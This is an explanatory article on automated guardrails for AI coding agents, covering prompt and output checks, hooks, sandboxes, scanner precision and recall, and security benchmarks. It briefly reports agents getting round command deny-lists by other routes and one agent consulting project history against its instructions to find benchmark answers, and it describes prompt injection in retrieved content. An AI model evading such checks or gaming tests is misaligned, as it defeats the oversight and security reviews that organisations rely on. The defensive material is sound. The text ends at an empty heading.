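# Runtime guardrails for AI-generated code: output filtering, prompt validation and provenance tracking

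## What the controls check and where they sit

Runtime guardrails for AI-generated code are automatic checks that organisations place between an AI model that writes software and the codebase that receives it. A guardrail can allow, change, block or flag the model's inputs or outputs while the model works. The model is usually a coding agent, which reads a repository (a project's files and their history), edits the files and runs commands to complete a programming task. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot are examples. Agents edit files and run commands faster than a person can read them, so organisations automate part of the review.

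Output filtering checks generated code or proposed commands before anyone accepts or runs them. Prompt validation checks what enters the model, both what the developer sends and what the agent retrieves by itself. Some organisations also keep a provenance record of which model or person wrote which code, and when. This record doesn't block code or commands, but organisations need it to find agent-written code later.

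### What a security policy contains

Every check applies a rule from a security policy, which sets out the code, data, packages and actions an organisation allows. Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a file-upload endpoint (an address to which customers can send files) to a web service. The agent writes a working endpoint, but it builds a database query by pasting the uploaded file's name into the query text, adds a new package (ready-made code from outside the company) to read image sizes, and copies an access key for the company's storage account into a source file. Each of these choices falls under a different part of the policy.

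| Part of the policy | A typical rule | Where the upload task meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness classes | No query may contain user input as raw text | The query contains the file name |
| Secrets | No keys or passwords in source files | The access key |
| Approved packages | Only packages on the company's list | The image package is new |
| Licences | No package whose licence would force the company to publish its own code | The image package's licence |
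| Data handling | No customer data in prompts | The developer pastes a customer's file into the prompt as a test case |
| Permitted actions | Agents may run tests but may not publish code unchecked | The agent tries to send its work to the shared repository |

A company can take its weakness classes from the public, numbered list of software flaw types maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, which ranks the worst of them each year. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection, the flaw in the example's query, second. It lets an attacker choose a file name that the database will execute as an instruction. Unrestricted upload of dangerous file types, another likely fault in such an endpoint, is twelfth. Hard-coded credentials, such as the example's access key, ranked 22nd a year earlier and are now just outside the top 25, on a supplementary list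 from MITRE (2025).

Unsafe output is code or a command that creates a security weakness or causes damage. Non-compliant output breaks one of the organisation's rules, whether or not anyone can exploit it. The query in the example is unsafe even at a company whose policy never mentions databases. The image package is non-compliant because nobody has approved it, even if it has no flaws. The access key is both unsafe and non-compliant.

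Coding agents often break a project's rules even when their code works. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, turned the contributor documentation of 12 open-source projects into 823 rules, each with a small program to check it, and ran four models in two agent frameworks on 500 tasks. Depending on the model and framework, the patches passed the projects' tests in 75% to 94% of runs, yet the agents broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. In one run the agent wrote a working patch for Django, a web framework, but used a test style that Django's guidelines forbid. Most of the rules concern documentation, style and tests, so the figure is weak evidence of how dangerous the code is. Some of the violations may also be checker errors, since two human annotators accepted 87.2% of a sample of 150 checkers.

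These rules also differ between projects, so a company can't simply buy a finished policy. Django requires an issue number in the commit message, and Flask, another web framework, prohibits one.

### From prompt to merged code

The earliest check can run on the prompt before it is sent to the model vendor. If a developer has pasted in a customer's file, the check can search for personal data and keys and block the prompt. One way to add such a check is with a hook, a script that the coding tool runs automatically at a set point. Anthropic's guide to hooks in Claude Code covers hooks that run when the user submits a prompt, before the agent uses a tool, and afterward.

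Next the agent collects source files, bug reports, web pages and the results of its own commands. It also reads any rules file, a text file of instructions in the repository, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. Retrieved content can carry a prompt injection, which is text in a file, web page or tool result that tries to redirect the model that reads it. A check at this stage can examine the content itself or only its source. For its Copilot cloud agent, which runs on GitHub's servers, GitHub filters out hidden text and withholds comments by people who lack write access to the repository. This stage may be the least guarded. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined versions of three open-source coding agents, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands, and found that all three checked output but none checked input.

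As the agent writes code, a hook can start a static analyzer after each edit. This program looks for weaknesses in code without running it and reports each one as an alert tied to a rule and a line. In the upload task, it could raise one alert for the query and another for the key while the agent is still working on the file, when the problems are easier to fix. However, it may also flag half-written code only because the rest of it does not exist yet.

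A proposed command needs a different kind of check, because it can do harm as soon as it runs. To add the image package, the agent must run an installer, which may execute code from the internet. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, describes an experimental tool called Prempti that intercepts each of a coding agent's actions before it happens and either allows it, denies it or asks the user. Its default rules cover, among other things, files outside the project folder, stored credentials, destructive commands and installs from hosts known to be malicious. Other tools use a permission classifier, a model that decides whether a coding agent's action may run.

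When the agent finishes a piece of work, it makes a commit, a saved set of changes in the project's history. A check at this point can examine exactly what is about to enter that history. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), a case study of one person's private repository, describes a script that runs 17 fixed checks before the version-control program git accepts a commit, including a search for text that looks like a secret. The timing matters because once the access key is in a shared history, deleting the line no longer helps and the company has to replace the key.

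The next step is the push, which sends commits to the shared repository. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a check at this step on a case very close to the upload task. A user asked Copilot to add a search endpoint to a small web service. The agent pasted user input into a database query, ran the tests, which passed, and tried to push. A monitor called FORGE blocked the push because the agent had not run static analysis since the edit, and returned that reason to the agent. The agent ran the analyzer, got an SQL injection alert, rewrote the query, scanned again and pushed successfully. FORGE keeps a graph of which events depended on which, so a scan counts only if it came after the edit. The demonstration gives no success rate, and as Palumbo and colleagues note, any flaw the analyzer misses also gets past FORGE.

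The last place for checks is the pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the main codebase. The whole change is now visible, and there is time for slower checks. GitHub runs the static analyzer CodeQL on its cloud agent's work, compares new packages with a database of known malware and severe vulnerabilities, and scans for secrets. The agent tries to fix any problems before it completes the pull request. A human must still review and merge the result, and the person who assigned the task can't approve it. GitHub also records provenance by signing the agent's commits, naming the developer as co-author and linking each commit to a log of the session.

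Checking everything at the pull request would be simpler but too late to stop a customer's file from reaching the vendor or an installer from running. Much of what a policy forbids also leaves no trace in the finished code. Dang and colleagues found that, in runs where the agent solved its task, 50.3% of violations were in the agent's steps rather than in what it delivered. In a typical case, the agent committed code without first running the test suite.

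### Fixed rules and model judgement

A fixed rule always gives the same answer for the same input. It might compare a package name with a list, search for text in the format of an access key, or refuse a push until a scan has passed. In a model-judged check, the tool sends a model the code or command and a question about it, and the model returns a verdict. Claude Code hooks support both, and Anthropic recommends model-judged checks for decisions that require judgement.

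Fixed rules work well for the access key and the package. It is harder to check whether the upload endpoint lets one customer open another's files, because that depends on who should have access, which no pattern in the text can settle. A model has a clear advantage here, but its errors are less predictable. Palumbo and colleagues, who use both kinds of rule, call the model-judged ones inherently probabilistic and treat their error rate under attack as an open problem. Kim and colleagues add that large models generalise better than small purpose-built detectors but need more time and computing, and that attackers who adapt to a model-based detector often get past it.

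In *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026) doubt that a second model solves much, since whatever tricks the coding agent may also trick its supervisor. They are equally critical of lists of forbidden commands, citing reports of agents that achieved a forbidden command's effect by another route. These reports are not measurements, but Anthropic acknowledges the underlying weakness in its documentation. It says that a Claude Code rule on shell commands matches the text of the command and does not cover the same program started in another form. Although a fixed rule matches text predictably, it therefore doesn't make what happens on the machine equally predictable.

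### Advice and enforcement

According to Anthropic's documentation, an instruction in a rules file, such as "never put keys in source files", shapes what the model tries to do, but Claude Code itself, not the model, enforces permission rules. It applies deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow allow rule cannot override a broad deny rule.

When Dang and colleagues told agents where to find a project's rules and asked them to look before starting, the agents tried to open the documents in only 28.9% of runs. When all the rules were in one local file, the agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, and the share of applicable rules they obeyed rose by 8.75 percentage points, though they still broke about a third of them. These results suggest that advice helps, but a company that can't tolerate a key in its source code needs a control that blocks code containing one.

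A hook script that runs before a command can block it by finishing with exit code 2 (an exit code is the number a program returns to report how it ended). Claude Code then cancels the command and passes the script's explanation to the agent, which can try something else. According to Anthropic's guide, on most events the action proceeds if the script ends with another error code and prints no valid verdict, unless the administrator has set failures to block. A script that crashes may therefore let through the action it was meant to check.

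The same rule can be advisory or binding, depending on a setting. Prempti's monitor mode only logs what each rule would have done, and CNCF recommends starting in that mode and adjusting the rules before turning on blocking. Who controls the setting also matters. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* separates requirements, which administrators set and users can't override, from defaults, which users can change during a session.

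Beneath these controls, an organisation can add a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so they hold however a command is written. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the matter to two questions, "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?" The sandbox determines the first, and approval rules determine the second. OpenAI (2026) describes using both when it runs Codex internally. The agent works in a sandbox, reaches listed network destinations freely, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones.

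Sandboxes also have gaps. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* warns staff that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers shell commands but not the tool the agent uses to read files, so protected files also need a permission rule. Sandboxes also don't check code for flaws. The faulty query in the upload task is an ordinary edit to an ordinary project file, so any sandbox that lets the agent do its job will allow it.

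### Measuring accuracy and cost

Suppose a scanner examines 1,000 changes, 50 of which really break a rule. It flags 60 changes, and 40 of those are real violations. Four figures describe the result:

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are real violations: 40 of 60, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of real violations that the scanner flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- The miss rate is the share of real violations let through: 10 of 50, or 20%. It always equals one minus recall.
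- The false positive rate is the share of acceptable items that the scanner wrongly flags: 20 of 950, or 2.1%.

A third of this scanner's alarms are false, although its false positive rate is only 2.1%, because that rate is a share of the changes that break no rule, not of the alarms. A vendor who quotes one figure and a developer who complains about the other may both be right. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, also depends on how common violations are. If *b* is the share of changes that break a rule, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). With the same scanner and only 5 real violations in 1,000 changes, precision drops from 67% to 16%. A scanner that does well on a test set full of flaws can therefore produce mostly false alarms in a codebase where flaws are rare.

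Accuracy must be weighed against five drawbacks. One is delay. GitHub warns that Copilot's hooks hold up the agent while they run, and advises keeping each under five seconds. Simple fixed rules run well within that limit. The checkers that Dang and colleagues built took 120 to 215 milliseconds to audit a complete run. Model-judged checks take longer and also use extra tokens, the units of text that model vendors charge for. A blocked push uses more tokens still, because the agent must read the reason, repair the code and try again.

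Interruptions distract developers. Vyskočil and colleagues accept that approving every command by hand is effective, but argue that it cancels the benefit of having an agent and that most developers sooner or later choose "allow all". False alarms waste the time of whoever investigates them, and may teach people to ignore real ones. Checks can also make tasks fail, either by stopping legitimate work or because the agent uses up its effort on satisfying them. Such failures are not inevitable. When Dang and colleagues supplied the file of rules, the share of tasks solved changed by no more than two percentage points for any model.

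### What each kind of evidence can show

Any claim that a check works depends on an oracle, the independent test an experiment uses to decide whether code is secure or works correctly. Independence is hard to ensure. If the same static analyzer guides the agent's repairs and evaluates the result, the agent may only have learned to avoid that analyzer's warnings, and the upload endpoint could pass with its query still open to attack.

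Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks in which the violations are already known, so they are the best source for miss rates and false positive rates. But their mix of flaws is artificial, so precision measured on them does not carry over to a company's own code. Controlled experiments on models run the same tasks with and without a check, so a difference in the results has a clear cause. They can show that returning an alert to the agent leads it to repair the query, but not whether a tired developer would have switched the scanner off.

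Researchers need experiments with people to measure what reviewers notice and what they approve without reading. These experiments usually involve small groups and short sessions, and participants who know someone is watching may take more care than they would at work.

Repository studies cover code that people merged, in larger quantities than any experiment can. But projects that adopt a check tend to differ from those that don't in ways that also affect their security, and without a reliable provenance record, researchers may not know which lines an agent wrote.

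Records from deployed systems come closest to showing what happens when a company's own developers use these controls every day. They can include counts of blocked commands, approvals and incidents, but they don't show recall, because nobody examines and labels everything that a check let through. A count of blocked pushes also doesn't show how many were averted leaks and how many were false alarms. Often the organisation that publishes the record also sells the tool. OpenAI's account of its internal use of Codex describes the controls down to the configuration files but gives no figure for how much unsafe output they stopped.

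## Benchmarks of generated code and of the scanners that check it

### How often unchecked code is insecure

The case for scanning generated code depends on how often models write insecure code when nobody checks it. The best-known estimate comes from Veracode, a company that sells security scanners. In Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), models wrote secure code in 56% of tasks on average, compared with 55% in the first edition. The latest round tested 11 new models on 80 tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best, at 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%. The prompts did not mention security. According to Veracode's press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the models ran without the tools, guardrails or reviewers that a company would add. The release does not include the test used to decide whether code was secure, so the results are hard to compare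 with others.

Some researchers run the generated program and attack it. A successful attack proves the flaw is real, but a failed one does not prove the code is safe. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) built 450 tasks from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the code that had contained the flaw, described what it should do without mentioning security, and had six agents rewrite it. Hidden tests checked whether the program worked and whether a known attack succeeded. The agents wrote working code in 73.6% to 91.3% of tasks, but code that both worked and resisted the attack in only 16.4% to 25.1%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best.

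In one task, the agent had to rebuild a service that imports archives of settings files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 wrote 207 lines, compiled the project, ran 33 checks of its own, and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But it read the files with a default loader that lets a file's author choose which kinds of object the program creates, and it failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used the safe loader from the same library and passed.

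*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced SusVibes, a similar test on real Python projects. The best agent in that study solved 11.8% of tasks correctly and securely. The security company Endor Labs now runs SusVibes on commercial agents, which it tells to follow security best practices. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, September 2026) reported scores of 37.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 wrote 156 working patches, of which 89 (57%) failed the security tests.

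Models do better on smaller tasks. In BaxBench, a model writes a small web backend from a specification, and the benchmark runs real exploits against it. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 attempt 28 backends. It wrote 26 that worked, and 17 of those, or 61% of the 28, resisted every exploit. BaxBench's own published result for this model is similar, at 56% of tasks correct and secure. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) had 32 models write single functions for 119 tasks, with 100 attempts at each. Among the newest flagship models, the share of functions that worked but were vulnerable to the attack ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

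| Source | What the model writes | Model | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | One function | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| Farinha | A small web backend | Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 61% |
| Haynes | A feature of a real project | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87% | 37% |
| Wu and colleagues | Part of a real project that once had a flaw | Claude Fable 5 | about 90% | 25% |

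The models differ from row to row, so task size alone may not explain the drop. The last column probably overstates general security, because each test checks for only a few flaws. Farinha points out that a BaxBench scenario includes one to four security tests, and the whole benchmark covers 13 types of weakness. Errors also occur in the other direction, because some BaxBench tests log in with the password `pass1` and count a backend that requires at least eight characters as broken.

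### Why the rates differ

Veracode tests four types of weakness, and pass rates differ widely among them. The models it tested passed 87% of tasks on cryptographic algorithms and 83% on SQL injection. They passed only 15% on cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in other people's browsers, and 12% on log injection, which lets an attacker forge log entries. The 56% average therefore depends as much on Veracode's choice of weaknesses as on the models' skill.

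Wu and colleagues found a similar spread. Across all six models, agents produced working, secure code in 34.3% of tasks on memory errors but only 0.7% of tasks on information exposure. Their explanation is that a careful programmer adds a bounds check even if not asked, as part of writing good code, whereas a specification rarely states which data a response must withhold.

Results also depend on the programming language and its libraries. Santos de Moura and colleagues looked at functions that verify the signature on a login token. Of those that worked, 73% were insecure in Go and 4% in Python. The Python library won't decode a token unless the code specifies the algorithm, so models specify it. Veracode's pass rates range from 63% for Python to 30% for Java. The flaws tested may also differ between languages, so such gaps don't show that one language is safer. Wu and colleagues attribute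 much of the difference between languages in their results to the mix of flaws tested.

Agents also copy flaws from the code around them. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents identical tasks in repositories that differed only in how secure the existing code was. On 96 web backends, insecure neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure results by only 3.4% on average. On 20 tasks in real C and C++ projects, the share of secure implementations was 35.4% lower when similar code elsewhere in the project was insecure. When asked to explain flawed code, the agents answered in 76.5% of cases that they had followed another place in the project. A company with an old, flawed codebase can therefore expect worse results than agents get on a benchmark built on clean projects.

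Scores also depend on the program that runs the model. Claude Fable 5 scored 29% on SusVibes in the coding tool Cursor, according to Endor Labs, but 19.6% in Claude Code. Whether memorised answers count also affects the score, because the original fixes are public and a model may have seen them in training. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 beats Fable 5.1 by 46.4% to 41.3% if memorised solutions count, but loses by 37.4% to 32.4% if they are excluded. *Is AI Coding Safe?* (Compagna, 2026) reports that, in earlier tests, one agent looked up the answer in the project's history in 163 of 200 tasks, although its instructions forbade this.

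The attack tests don't support Veracode's conclusion that security has stalled, at least as a general claim. Santos de Moura and colleagues compared three successive generations in each of seven model families, and in every family the newest flagship produced code that was both working and secure more often than the oldest. The best SusVibes score in Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* rose from 24% at the end of May 2026 to 37.4% in September. One reason for the disagreement may be that Veracode's test includes log injection, to which Santos de Moura and colleagues found nearly all working code vulnerable in every family and generation.

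Newer models can also get worse at particular things. The latest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek write more code that an attacker can stall with a crafted search term. Earlier models used a plain text search for the same task, while the new ones treat the user's search term as a regular expression, a type of search pattern that can take extremely long to evaluate. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to rerun their security checks whenever they change models.

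Even with the best of these agents, someone has to check which patches are safe. Haynes estimates that reading all 156 of Fable 5.1's working patches, at half an hour each and $100 an hour, would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's whole run. A scanner is useful if it can do part of this checking cheaply and reliably.

### How scanners find flaws in code

Take the upload endpoint again. In Python, its faulty query might look like this:

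```python
name = request.files["file"].filename
query = "SELECT id FROM uploads WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
db.execute(query)
```

The simplest kind of scanner rule is a text pattern, such as a search for any line that contains both `execute(` and a plus sign. It runs in milliseconds and works on half-written code. Here it finds nothing, because the plus sign is on the second line and the call is on the third. It would also flag a harmless comment that warns developers never to write `execute(a + b)`. Wu and colleagues found this weakness while building their benchmark. Some of the security tests they inherited searched the source text, and flawed code could pass them if it contained the right comment. They rewrote the tests to attack the running program.

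A syntax-tree rule describes a pattern in the structure of the code, such as a call to `execute` whose argument joins two strings. The scanner parses the file into a tree in which every call, assignment and expression is a node, then searches the tree for that pattern. Comments and line breaks don't affect the match. But this rule also misses the flaw, because the argument on the third line is a variable called `query`.

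To catch it, the scanner has to know where the contents of `query` came from. Data-flow tracking, also known as taint analysis, works this out as follows:

1. The scanner marks the sources, the places where outside data enters the program. The uploaded file's name is one.
2. It follows the data from each source through the program, here into `name` and then into `query`.
3. It drops the trail if the data passes through a sanitizer, a function that makes it harmless.
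4. It raises an alert if the trail reaches a sink, an operation that is dangerous with outside data, such as `execute`.

The alert can list every step on the trail, which helps the developer or agent repair the code. The usual repair is `db.execute("SELECT id FROM uploads WHERE name = ?", (name,))`. This sends the file name to the database separately from the query, so the database never executes it as an instruction. A good scanner treats only the first argument of `execute` as dangerous, so it raises no alert on the repaired code.

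The accuracy of data-flow tracking depends on its lists of sources, sinks and sanitizers. If a company's own function for cleaning file names isn't listed as a sanitizer, the scanner will raise false alarms wherever developers use it. If customer data arrives through an internal message queue that isn't listed as a source, the scanner will miss real flaws. Tracking also takes longer than matching, since the scanner may have to follow a value through many functions and files. The rules in Semgrep, a common scanner, look much like the code they match and apply to the syntax tree, with data-flow tracking as an option. CodeQL, another common scanner, turns the codebase into a database and runs queries on it, many of which track data.

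### Secrets and packages

Secrets such as access keys need other detection methods, because a key is only a piece of text and is dangerous because of the access it gives. Many services give their keys a fixed prefix and length, and a text pattern finds these with few false alarms. For keys without a known format, scanners can measure how random a string looks, usually by its Shannon entropy, *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the share of the string's characters that are character *i*. Eight identical letters score 0 bits per character, and a string of 16 different characters scores 4.

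Keys score high on randomness, but so do checksums and other harmless identifiers. A password like `summer2026` has neither a known format nor much randomness, so a scanner can find it only from its surroundings, such as a variable named `password`. Some scanners also query the service that issued a key to check whether it still works, which separates live keys from old ones and from made-up examples in documentation.

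Package checks look at names and versions. The scanner reads the file that lists the project's packages and works out which other packages these will bring in. It looks up each one in the registry, the public store from which installers download packages, to see whether it exists, who publishes it and under what licence. It then compares the version with advisories, which are public notices of vulnerable or malicious releases. An advisory lookup is fast and rarely flags a version that doesn't have the flaw, but the project may never use the faulty part of the package.

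Models also sometimes invent packages. In the upload task, an agent might import an image library that sounds right but doesn't exist. Normally the install just fails. But an attacker who notices that models keep producing the same name can publish a malicious package under it. After that, the install succeeds and the attacker's code runs. Checking that the package exists no longer helps, and advisories help only after someone has reported it. A scanner can still flag packages that are only a few days old or have very few users. Allowing only approved packages avoids the problem, but it also blocks good packages that nobody has reviewed yet. Either check has to run before the install command.

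### CodeShield

Meta designed *CodeShield* to scan generated code while the user or agent waits for it. It uses text patterns and Semgrep rules, supports eight programming languages and covers more than 50 types of weakness. Meta released it with its Llama 3 models and has since made it part of LlamaFirewall, a set of guardrails for agents. Meta uses these guardrails in production, according to *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025).

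CodeShield saves time by scanning in two tiers. A light scan takes less than 100 milliseconds, and a more thorough one, which takes about 300 milliseconds on average, follows only if the first finds something suspicious. In Meta's deployments, about 90% of inputs needed only the light scan, which typically took under 70 milliseconds, while the rest could take more than 300. If the two groups took exactly 70 and 300 milliseconds, the average would be 93 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the minutes an agent spends on a task.

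Since only suspicious code reaches the second tier, the thorough scan can clear false alarms but can't find a flaw that the light scan missed. CodeShield's recall is therefore at most that of its first tier, a drawback that Meta's figures don't show.

Meta reports that the detector inside CodeShield has a precision of 96% and a recall of 79%. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), a Meta paper that recommends CodeShield for production code from Llama models, gives these figures, but they predate CodeShield. They first appeared in *Purple Llama CyberSecEval* (2023), for which Meta's researchers labelled 50 model outputs per language by hand and compared the labels with the detector's results.

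With only fifty outputs, a recall of 79% for one language would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points either way if half of them were insecure. The outputs also came from Meta's own benchmark, which uses the same detector to decide whether a model's code is insecure. The detector may do less well on flaws that the benchmark does not cover. The outputs came from 2023 models, which wrote simpler code than today's agents do.

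### Scanners against human reviewers

An independent comparison gives much lower figures for two widely used scanners. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) used 1,080 Python samples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. Each task targeted one type of weakness. One reviewer examined every sample for that weakness, and a second independently checked one sample per task. The two agreed closely (Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.94), and a faculty expert settled the disagreements they could not resolve.

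The reviewers judged 61% of the samples secure, while Semgrep passed 60% and CodeQL 80%. Semgrep agreed with the reviewers on only 65% of individual samples, and CodeQL on 61%. Semgrep's total was close to the reviewers' because it missed about as many flaws as it raised false alarms. The counts in the table below are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

| Scanner | Samples flagged | Of these, really vulnerable | Vulnerable samples missed | Precision | Recall |
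|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 430 | 225 | 195 | 52% | 54% |
| CodeQL | 215 | 145 | 275 | 67% | 34% |
| Only where both agree | 165 | 125 | 295 | 76% | 30% |

Agreement with the reviewers is a poor measure here, because 61% of the samples were secure and a scanner that passed every sample would also have matched the reviewers 61% of the time. The agreement figures also don't quite fit the published precision and recall, which imply about 63% for Semgrep and 68% for CodeQL. Recall matters more to a company that wants to block unsafe code, and CodeQL missed about two thirds of the vulnerable samples. Requiring both scanners to flag a sample made the alarms more reliable but let through even more flaws.

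These results are limited because GPT-4o is an old model and short Python exercises differ from changes to a large codebase. The reviewers also looked only for the weakness that each task targeted and didn't check whether the scanners' other alerts were correct, so CodeQL may have been more useful than the table suggests. Still, Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an older study of code from GitHub Copilot that supports the same conclusion. CodeQL found the targeted weakness in 18% of samples, and human reviewers found it in 74%. Even if all of CodeQL's alerts were correct, it found only about a quarter of the flaws.

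This is also a reason to be careful with benchmarks that use a scanner to judge whether code is secure. CodeQL classified GPT-4o's code as secure in 80% of Firouzi and Ghafari's samples, while the reviewers did so in 61%.

### False alarms when flaws are rare

The share of insecure code in these benchmarks is high because researchers choose tasks where security is easy to get wrong. Most everyday changes, such as adding a button or correcting a label, give an agent little chance to introduce a vulnerability. A scanner's precision will therefore probably be lower in daily use than in testing.

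Suppose CodeShield scans 1,000 snippets, of which 44% are insecure, as in Veracode's tests. With a recall of 79%, it flags 348 of the 440 insecure snippets. With a precision of 96%, it also flags about 14 of the 560 secure ones, a false positive rate of 2.6%. If only 5% of the snippets were insecure, and the recall and false positive rate stayed the same, precision would fall to about 62%.

| | 440 of 1,000 insecure | 50 of 1,000 insecure |
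|---|---|---|
| Insecure snippets flagged | 348 | about 40 |
| Secure snippets flagged | 14 | about 25 |
| Precision | 96% | 62% |
| Insecure snippets let through | 92 | about 10 |
| Insecure share of what gets through | 14% | 1% |

More than a third of the alarms are now false, but that is only 25 false alarms in 1,000 snippets, and the scanner still removes most of the flaws in both cases.

The 62% precision assumes that 44% of Meta's hand-labelled sample was insecure. At a 5% flaw rate, the precision would be 75% if the true share was 30%, and 46% if it was 60%. The same calculation with the figures from Firouzi and Ghafari's study gives a precision of 14% for CodeQL and 8% for Semgrep, so a developer would have to look at about seven CodeQL alerts, or twelve from Semgrep, to find one real flaw. A company can avoid these estimates by labelling a few hundred of its own alerts and counting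 how many were right.

### What scanners cannot see

Some flaws can't be identified from the code alone because they depend on what the software is for. For example, an endpoint that returns any file by its number is fine if the files are product photos for a public catalogue, but it needs an authorisation check if they are customers' invoices.

Compagna describes a real case from Home Assistant, home automation software that served its error log through a route that skipped the login check. The log could contain sensitive data, and anyone on the network could read it. Fable 5.1 was the only agent on Endor Labs' leaderboard to rebuild this feature securely. It had read the code that serves static files and found that such routes bypass the login check. Developers who know about this problem could write a scanner rule for it, but a general scanner has no basis for flagging a static file.

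Business logic raises the same difficulty. A shop that lets a customer use one voucher twice, or refunds more than the customer paid, may have no dangerous function call in its code, and so no source or sink for a scanner to connect. Other flaws depend on the order of correct steps. In Haynes's example, Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs, stored the new length of an array before copying the data. Each line was fine by itself, and every functional test passed, but in that order the compiled program could write outside the array. Scanners also miss flaws in ordinary code that their rules could cover but don't. Firouzi and Ghafari found a check on redirect addresses that was meant to keep users on one company's site but could let some outside addresses through. Neither Semgrep nor CodeQL flagged it, and GPT-4o repeatedly presented it as secure.

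Scanners miss some of the same kinds of vulnerability that models often introduce. Data-flow tracking is well suited to finding SQL injection, which the models Veracode tested avoided in 83% of tasks. But the agents that Wu and colleagues tested wrote working, secure code in only 18.3% of access-control tasks and 0.7% of information-exposure tasks, where scanners have the least information to work from.

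A model acting as reviewer may catch some vulnerabilities in generated code. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. But all of the code was vulnerable, so the test couldn't measure false positives, and an agent that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. Different models also make different mistakes. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, at least one of the six agents solved 44% of the tasks securely, compared with 25.1% for the best single agent.

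## Experiments that return a scanner's findings to the model

Scanners miss many flaws, but an agent can still repair the ones they find. In a scan-and-revise loop, the coding tool arranges this without a person:

1. The model writes code.
2. A static analyzer scans it.
3. If the scan raises alerts, the tool sends them to the model, usually with the rule, the line and a short explanation.
4. The model revises the code, and the tool scans it again.
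5. The loop ends when no alerts remain or when it reaches a limit, often five rounds.

In the upload task, one round should be enough to replace the faulty query. GitHub runs a similar loop on its cloud agent's work.

A clean second scan doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, though, and the model may have broken the endpoint while revising it. An experiment therefore needs a check for the flaw that is independent of the scanner, and a test of whether the code still works. Many studies skip the test of whether the code works. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of techniques for improving generated code and found that nearly three in ten of the reported improvements came without any figure for correctness.

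### Six methods compared

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) measures both the security of generated code and whether it works. It tests Qwen2.5 models with 14 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the much larger DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, on three sets of Python tasks that differ in how well a scanner's alerts match real flaws.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Oracle for security | Fit between alerts and flaws |
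|---|---|---|---|
| RiskyPy | 73 | A model acting as judge | Good, because its makers kept only tasks on which scanners had flagged a model's solution |
| SecEvalPlus | 140 | Security tests | Scanners rarely raise an alert |
| BaxBench | 84 | Attacks on the running server | The most common alert contradicts the task |

The baseline was a single attempt with no feedback. The researchers used Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own code without a scanner, as a control to measure how much improvement comes from revision alone.

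Two of the other methods, FDSP and PromSec, are earlier repair loops. FDSP gives the model a report from Bandit, a Python scanner, asks it for several repairs, and tries each one until Bandit reports nothing. PromSec alters a graph of the program, has a model rewrite the code to match, and uses Bandit only to score the result, without showing the model the alerts.

Lunghi and colleagues also designed two methods that interrupt the model while it is writing, and both run Semgrep after each completed line. In the first, Comment, the model introduces each block of code with a comment. If Semgrep raises an alert, the method deletes everything back to the last such comment, adds a line that begins "I will avoid this issue" and continues with Semgrep's message, and lets the model resume. The second, Steering, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, then adds the alert and a recommended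 repair to the end of the prompt. The prompt includes an instruction to follow the recommendation only if it doesn't conflict with the task.

Deleting the flagged line isn't always enough. In the upload task, if Semgrep flagged the database call, Steering would delete the call but keep the line above it, where the model built the faulty query. If the same alert returns, Steering therefore has the model start the whole program again. Scanning unfinished code can also raise alerts too early. Livshits (2026) points out in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that a partial program that hasn't yet cleaned a user's input may still do so further down.

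### What the loop gained and what it cost

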